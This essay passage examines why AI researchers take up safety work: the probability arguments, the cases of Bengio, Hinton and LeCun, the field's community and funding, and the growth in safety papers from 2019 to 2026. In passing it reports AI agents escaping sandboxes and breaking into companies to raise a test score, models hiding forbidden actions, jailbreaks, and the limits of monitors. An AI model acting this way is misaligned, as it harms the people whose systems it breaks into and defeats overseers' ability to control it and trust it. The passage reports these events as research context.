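centuries, including this one. At a risk of 20 per cent that is 4 centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 4.5. At a risk of 1 per cent it is 99 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, so a pessimist has no more reason to do the work than an optimist. Very large figures for the future require the risk to fall soon and stay low for a very long time. Some people expect well-behaved AI to bring that about, but this is another claim that needs its own evidence.

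Thorstad's objection is strong against arguments that rest on the far future, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting the eight billion people alive now. Jones's model excludes the value of future generations, and heavy spending was still justified in most of its simulations.

### Why 5 per cent is a different problem

Opponents of AI safety work sometimes compare it to Pascal's original wager, in which even a slim chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers that the median AI researcher's estimate is 5 per cent, which is far from vanishingly small, and that losses needn't be infinite to be unacceptable. That seems right. Many of the survey respondents may have had no settled belief behind their estimates, but the 5 per cent figure would have to be too high by a factor of many millions before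 the risk was comparable to the mugger's offer. The mugger also raises his offer whenever Pascal resists, whereas the researchers' odds don't depend on the size of the threat.

Each researcher still has only a very small chance of making the difference. If a field of 1,000 people cuts a 5 per cent risk by a hundredth, to 4.95 per cent, each person's equal share is a one-in-two-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. This is about five billion times Pascal's probability, but most people would find it hard to base a career on it. Astronomers on the asteroid search were in much the same position, since a catastrophic impact was very unlikely in their lifetimes and no single astronomer was likely to find the asteroid. People objected to the search for various reasons, but the low odds for each astronomer don't seem to have been one of them.

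The weak point is the assumption that research lowers the risk by a hundredth, which is a guess. Some safety work could raise the risk by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. Karnofsky's warning applies here. A researcher could accept the 5 per cent, reject every cut-off for small probabilities, and still reasonably prefer a job whose benefits are easier to see.

The premise that few people do the research weakens as the field grows, so anyone who relied on it in 2022 would need to check the field's current size before giving the same advice.

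### What changed for Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI might destroy humanity, but LeCun disagreed. According to Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of that year's public statement on extinction risk. All three know the technology about as well as anyone, so lack of expertise can't explain the disagreement.

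Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio summarises Hinton's reason for expecting such machines to pull far ahead of us. People pass on knowledge through speech at about 39 bits per second, so conveying one gigabyte would take six and a half years of non-stop talking. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so many copies of one system can study different things and pool the results. A machine that learned only as well as a person would therefore soon know far more than any person. This argument is about how capable AI could become, and a separate one is needed to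 explain why it would do harm.

Bengio had known for years why some people worried about AI. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI and understood the reasoning, but believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He thought it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so safety research seemed premature, and he was glad someone else was doing it.

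When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two, he was more struck by its command of language than by its errors, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He was unsettled because these gains had probably needed only more computing power, training and data, not a new principle. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Then he read more about safety, concluded that nobody knew how to make a capable AI controllable, and changed the direction of his research.

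Bengio changed his estimate of the risk before he changed his work, as did the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria. This supports the view that perceived probability helps explain which risks researchers work on. But he had understood Russell's argument well before he acted on it, and he attributes the delay mostly to his sense of identity. He wrote in 2023 that he had been "somehow looking the other way", because it is painful to think that one's work might be destructive. He told Time that year that he had found the realisation very challenging psychologically. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) called his earlier attitude motivated reasoning. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 made the same assumption.

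People who change their minds may be too quick to blame their old opinion on bias, since that explains how they could have been so wrong. Bengio's explanation is more believable than most because he gave it within months of changing his mind and warned that his new opinion could be biased too. Career incentives explain less, because he had a professorship and his field's highest honours and would have risked little by speaking up in 2019.

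A calculation doesn't seem to have persuaded Bengio either. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He also said that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and that not knowing, when the harm could be extreme, is a reason for caution. Worry also mattered more than estimated odds in the insurance experiments.

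### A safety laboratory in Montreal

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

*Introducing LawZero* sets out Bengio's plan to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Current language models learn to imitate people and then to please them. His "Scientist AI" would instead treat what people say as evidence to explain. If someone in a job interview says "I agree with you", the system would record only that the person said so, and would consider that they might just want the job. It would estimate the probability that a given statement is true. Engineers could then use it to supervise a more active system by checking whether each proposed action was likely to cause harm and blocking those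 that were. Bengio argues that a supervisor without goals would have no reason to lie. Nobody has yet shown that such a system could keep up with the most capable agents.

By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin", he told Goldman (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*. He did not reduce his efforts. In October he announced that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and asked researchers at the leading companies to consider leaving them. His optimism came from thinking that research could succeed, which is a reason to do more, even though a smaller perceived danger would normally be a reason to do less. He now has a stake in believing this, as he once had in believing that deep learning was harmless, and he acknowledges that many people who study catastrophic risk don't share his optimism.

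He also gave up little of his expertise by changing direction. He had worked for years on getting neural networks to reason, and the Scientist AI depends on that.

### Krueger on the field's silence

In 2012, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he concluded in *Facing AI extinction* that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on narrower tasks, such as driving a car. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. The worry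 also looked unscientific because no safe experiment can show whether a system would kill everyone.

Some of the evidence fits Krueger's account, since many of the researchers Gates and Field questioned didn't know the basic ideas of the field. But ignorance explains at most part of the neglect. Field's short warnings barely changed anyone's mind, and Bengio knew the arguments but wasn't persuaded until the technology improved. A culture of dismissal may have determined how much progress researchers had to see before reconsidering.

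Krueger also explained why someone might knowingly release a dangerous system. He thinks many people would accept a 1 per cent chance that the system escapes and kills everyone in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of becoming phenomenally rich and powerful. The person deciding would get the whole fortune but would be only one of the eight billion people at risk.

### Why LeCun is not worried

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), partly because he thinks large language models are a dead end. His alternative is "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world and predict what will happen in it (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

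He gave more reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, and that it isn't clever enough to control humanity. He also said that companies can adjust models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many areas at once. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft.

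His reasons support a low estimate better than an estimate of zero. He argues that current systems are too weak, but the fear is mostly about later ones. His argument about language models would also stop being reassuring if AMI Labs succeeds, because the company wants to build systems with the understanding of the world that he says language models lack. His case would then depend on gradual progress and good engineering.

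The comparison with aircraft shows where LeCun and Bengio differ. Engineers made flying safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. If AI fails in small ways first, and people respond, LeCun's confidence is reasonable. Several specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* fear that the first serious failure could be too large to learn from, or that developers will treat the small ones as acceptable.

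Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames the recent small failures, in which AI agents went rogue, on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. A faulty sandbox explains how OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July, but not why they then broke into other companies to improve a test score. Better containment would still have prevented the damage, and LeCun expects that kind of gradual repair.

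LeCun's company would gain if investors shared his opinion of language models, and LawZero would gain if they shared Bengio's fears, but these interests don't show which man is right. LeCun also calls effective altruism "super toxic", so he objects to the people who worry as well as to their arguments.

### A community to join

Professional identity kept Bengio from working on AI risk for years, but it can also draw people to the subject. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). They examine four activities that sustain it: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

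In one hypothetical account, a computer science student wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people debate the future of humanity, and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models, which helps make AI more capable, and reads safety research in her spare time. She never works out a probability herself. She probably picks up an estimate of the risk from the group, which also gives her friends, a purpose and a career plan.

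A community of this kind can make up for other colleagues' disapproval, which Kempner found could keep scientists away from a subject. Krueger told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared this suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A young researcher could bear that more easily if another group admired the work and could fund it.

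The same friendships can make it hard to lower an estimate. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the community mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that governments now listen to those claims. A researcher who came to think the risk negligible might lose a job, a social circle and a sense of purpose at once. Transformer describes people in a few cities who share offices, funders and sometimes homes. It also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into their animals' behavior.

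People in the field reply that they had practical reasons to build their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years elsewhere. Universities also lack the computing power to train the most advanced models. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers. These are good reasons for working quickly and in small groups, but they don't show that the ideas get enough criticism, and the article concludes that they do not. (Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, so it had little to gain from that conclusion.)

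AI safety researchers disagree openly. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven people accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Several thought the field was too insular, too fond of theory or too ready to put people off with extreme views. Turner and Belrose rejected the field's central fear, yet the interviewer still sought them out as specialists. But the interviewer approached only people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews would not include anyone who had stopped believing in it and left.

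Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that worry about AI risk comes from young people in Silicon Valley who meet to discuss science fiction, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important while keeping their shares. This description partly fits Jacob Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares but gave up his Anthropic ones. It doesn't fit Bengio or Hinton, who were already famous and had spent decades doing the engineering.

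A strong identity can also repel people who would be useful. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research. They find that this conflicts with how people in the field talk, partly because many of them have catastrophes from future systems in mind. Someone who makes hiring software fairer would qualify under the definition, but may not feel that the label fits or that she would be welcome. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

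## The growth of AI safety research from 2019 to 2026, and its possible causes

Some safety researchers told Krueger that they saw little reason to publish in the usual machine learning venues, but safety papers there have multiplied. Three leading conferences accepted a total of 9 in 2019, and two of those conferences alone accepted 999 in 2026. Much of this growth came from people with no visible tie to the safety movement, working on problems that AI companies need to solve anyway, so fear of catastrophe probably doesn't explain all of it. If it did, perceived probability would explain far more about where effort goes than it did for asteroids or colliders.

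### From 9 papers to 999

The figures come from a count of all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place in December.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
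| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, but that explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at 0.3 per cent, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. One of the three conferences is missing from the 2026 data, but this shouldn't distort that year's percentage much because all three have similar shares.

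A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or everything else, and then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. This method can miss a paper whose relevance appears only in the main text, or include one whose abstract mentions safety in passing. Such errors matter most in the early years. If the model misclassified one paper in 1,000 as safety, about 3 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 would be errors, but only about 12 of the 999 from 2026. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, although the rise is not in doubt.

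Silva used a similar method on ten conferences, including these three, and found 160 safety papers (1.5 per cent) in 2023 and 580 (4.0 per cent) in 2024. The match between the two counts is weaker evidence because both used models from the same developer and much the same classes. Silva also ran a second model, from a different developer, on a sample. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics. A human reader checked 30 cases where they disagreed and sided with the second model in 18, always because the first had wrongly kept a paper. Silva's closer second reading then removed 31 per cent of the papers first classed as safety, so counts without such a step are probably too high.

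Both counts leave out workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. They measure how far safety research has entered mainstream machine learning, which differs slightly from how much of it exists.

### How the boundary changes the count

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched safety keywords only. Silva's dataset includes 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety. Silva's method classed only 27 per cent of these as safety and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning.

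The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a much broader definition of safety research and counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose by 312 per cent, but safety was still only about 2 per cent of AI research.

Where a count draws the boundary of safety research can also create apparent growth. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, while a paper on fooling a chatbot counts as safety. Someone who switched to chatbots in 2023 after years of attacking image classifiers would be counted as a new safety researcher, even if their purpose hadn't changed. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

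### Papers grew faster than staff

The estimated number of full-time safety workers rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. Over the same period, safety papers at the three conferences increased fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The conferences' total number of papers grew about two and a half times, so the technical safety workforce grew more slowly than machine learning as a whole.

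The staff figures are rough. Their compiler looked at websites and LinkedIn pages, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. A researcher at one listed centre said that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. But even if the true 2025 figure were twice the estimate and the 2022 figure were right, the number of staff would have grown between five and six times, far less than the number of papers did.

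Affiliations and acknowledgements suggest that most of the new papers came from other researchers, rather than from the same people publishing much more. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on a prepared list, which included the leading AI companies. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers available to check had one. The number without such a link rose from 4 to 804.

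The search will have missed some links because it covered only listed organisations, first pages and the start of the acknowledgements. The people who did the count think they missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. Correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers in 2026. A bigger gap is that some authors may have read the safety movement's work, or attended one of its courses, without mentioning it anywhere.

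### What the timing allows

Safety's share of papers rose slowly until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year. The timing is roughly what would be expected if ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the cause. ICLR's submission deadline falls in the autumn before the meeting, ICML's in winter and NeurIPS's in May, so papers for ICLR 2023 were already in when ChatGPT came out. The 2024 conferences were the first for which every author had most of a year to respond.

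The timing of the growth is also consistent with public warnings having caused it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement on extinction risk followed in May. But these warnings came so soon after ChatGPT's release that timing alone can't distinguish their effect from ChatGPT's.

The topics of safety papers give a little evidence about why the field grew. In Silva's data, theoretical work on how an ideal agent should reason, long a speciality of the people most worried about extinction, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6 per cent in 2025 (about eight). Work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent over the same period, while the total number of safety papers grew greatly. Newcomers mostly studied the behaviour of chatbots, which is consistent with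 chatbots having drawn them to the field. The warnings may still have made the subject respectable enough for a student to propose it to a supervisor.

Government institutes came too late to start the jump. The first, Britain's, opened in November 2023, after the submission deadline for ICLR 2024. The institutes account for more of the growth in staff. The British institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart did not exist in 2022, and they had about 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate, or roughly a fifth of the increase over that period.

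The most alarming failures came too late to explain the growth. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, after researchers had submitted all 999 of that year's papers. Milder failures do fit the timing. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users were finding "jailbreaks", wordings that got it to ignore its restrictions, which gave researchers a fault that anyone with an internet connection could reproduce.

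Some of the growth can be explained without a specific event. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that publications had increased since 2016 and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

### Grants, training and jobs

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded about $7 million, most of it donated by Elon Musk, to 37 projects. In 2019 the three conferences still accepted only nine safety papers, so the money alone didn't make the subject mainstream. It may have helped sustain a small field until other people wanted to join.

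Later funders don't appear in many papers either. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 120 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, about 5 per cent. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led only 48 papers, or 2 per cent, though that was more than any other organisation on the list.

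These figures understate the effect of grants and training. Suppose a physics graduate spends a few months on a safety fellowship in 2022, starts a doctorate the next year and publishes four safety papers from a university that pays her a normal salary. The fellowship may have been the reason for all four papers, but none of them would have to mention it. MATS began in 2021, so people like her would have been publishing by 2024. A proper test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one.

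In the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count of AI safety research, the number of articles with an Indian author rose by 1,481 per cent between 2019 and 2024, with a Chinese author by 365 per cent, and with an American author by 66 per cent. American and British donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risk, and it's hard to see how they could have caused that pattern. India started from a low base, though, and a definition this broad includes a great deal of work unrelated to catastrophe.

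Companies have more direct influence. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together these make up at most 10 per cent of the total, since some papers may be counted twice. But hiring can also affect research at places that never collaborate with a company, if students choose topics that will help them get a job. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 20 per cent of companies' papers on generative AI and 14 per cent of universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and did little on policy or on risks after release. A doctoral student who wants to work at one of them therefore has a reason to write about alignment or testing, even if she thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction.

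### Money that depends on AI's success

The donors' wealth increasingly depends on the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by its agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

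Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. These pledges are not specifically for AI safety, but even a small part of them would be a lot of money for a field of this size.

Safety budgets could therefore grow because AI is profitable, even if no donor thinks a catastrophe has become more likely. They could also shrink for reasons unrelated to the danger. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted cited a 10 per cent estimate of this chance from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and thought the chance might well be higher. Another suggested that the loss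 might not matter much, since money for safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

The field also needs people who can use the additional money. Coefficient Giving is advertising for founders through *Project Tailwind*, which describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". It is probably advertising because it has trouble finding suitable people, at least for the problems it cares about most.

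### Problems that products share

Four topics make up 73 per cent of the safety papers at the three conferences:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (657 papers)
- alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended (457)
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors (298)
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults (286).

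All of these have ordinary commercial uses. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to follow instructions and resist customers who try to trick it into promising refunds. By contrast, only 34 papers in the eight years were about scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Nine were about controlling a model that may be working against its users, and three were about biological risks. Silva similarly found only 28 papers out of 2,182 on these three topics and tests for dangerous capabilities combined. In Silva's sample, 37 per cent of safety abstracts described no harm.

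A paper's topic doesn't show why someone chose to study it. Some people work on interpretability because they fear that a future model will deceive us. The small number of papers on catastrophic risks may also have practical causes. Until recently, few models were capable enough to scheme in ways worth studying, and people who find that a model can help make a virus have good reason not to publish the details. Both explanations concern what researchers can study and publish rather than how likely they think a disaster is.

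AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, and safety overtook it in 2025. If ChatGPT had simply made researchers worry more about AI's effects, one might expect ethics to have grown as well. One difference between the fields is their methods. About 94 per cent of safety papers used automated measurements and 1 per cent studied people, compared with 69 and 11 per cent of ethics papers.

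AI safety research may have grown partly because experiments became easier to run. A student can now produce a paper within months by downloading a language model, devising a new attack, running it against a standard set of questions and reporting how often it works. This requires no volunteers, ethics board approval or hospital records. In 2018 there were almost no models worth attacking in this way. The comparison with AI ethics research suggests that ease of experiment contributed to the growth, although donors and the public warnings of 2023 also favoured safety over ethics.

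Safety research also seems to bring researchers citations. The Observatory's safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A few very famous papers could account for much of that gap, and the average covers a broad field before the recent surge. Still, researchers who moved into safety don't seem to have suffered the usual penalty for changing subject. Many probably hadn't moved far, since they were already training or attacking neural networks.

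### Whether the odds mattered

AI researchers' median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent from 2016 to 2023, but this is limited evidence against rising fear as a cause, because most of the growth came after 2023 and no later figures from the same survey are available. Moreover, safety's share of papers rose by only seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026. If 70 researchers in every 1,000 had raised their estimate from 5 to 25 per cent and gone into safety, that could account for the whole increase, and the median would still be 5 per cent.

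The mean would have risen by 1.4 points in this example. The surveyed mean actually fell between 2022 and 2023, so there is no sign that such a shift had begun by then. It could have happened later, as models improved. Bengio changed his estimate and then his work, and he is unlikely to be the only researcher who did.

AI safety research seems to have grown mainly because it became feasible, publishable and useful. This explains why the jump followed ChatGPT, why newcomers chose the topics they did and why so few had links to the organisations most worried about catastrophe. If researchers had come to think catastrophe more likely, that could also explain the timing, but it doesn't easily explain why people newly afraid of extinction would write hundreds of papers on jailbreaks and only a few dozen on scheming. Some worried researchers might have chosen jailbreaks, though, because they were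 a problem they could work on.

Only the people who wrote the 999 papers could settle the question of motive, and nobody seems to have asked them. A survey could ask what they were working on in 2021, why they changed topics, and how likely they thought a catastrophe was before and after the change.

Safety's share of accepted papers could rise because researchers submitted more safety papers or because reviewers became more favorable to them. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so someone could check this for at least one conference. If reviewers rejected safety papers unusually often in 2019 but not in 2026, part of the growth would be work that researchers already wanted to do in 2019.

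### Teams that closed or changed direction

While the number of papers rose, some of the best-known safety teams disappeared. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Six people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team got far less than that, from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

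The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, at least eight more researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026).

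None of this suggests that anyone at OpenAI had decided the danger was smaller. When the company set up the team, it called superintelligence a possible threat to human existence and admitted having no way to control it. Incentives explain this episode better than beliefs do, because computing power was scarce and products that brought in money needed it too.

Closing a team doesn't always end its work. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to do similar research, and Schulman followed in August. The number of safety papers doubled the next year. But the loss of a team like this one could matter a great deal and still barely affect the number of papers. Twenty per cent of a leading company's computing power would have allowed experiments that no university could attempt, and several hundred papers on jailbreaks wouldn't replace those experiments.

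Other teams kept their staff but changed what they worked on. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks, which meant working out in full how they produce their answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that the team would now choose problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, prefer those it was unusually well placed to solve, and test its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader described being influenced by a study in which Anthropic looked inside one of its models to see how it behaved when it suspected it was being tested.

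Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months. It had found it difficult to give a complete account of how a model works, but was making better progress at translating a model's internal activity into words. The company already uses monitors built on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

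Another reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less dependable way to catch misbehaviour. The observed failures clearly redirected effort, but among people who already worked on safety. These researchers moved towards problems that were more urgent and easier to make progress on, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to worry.
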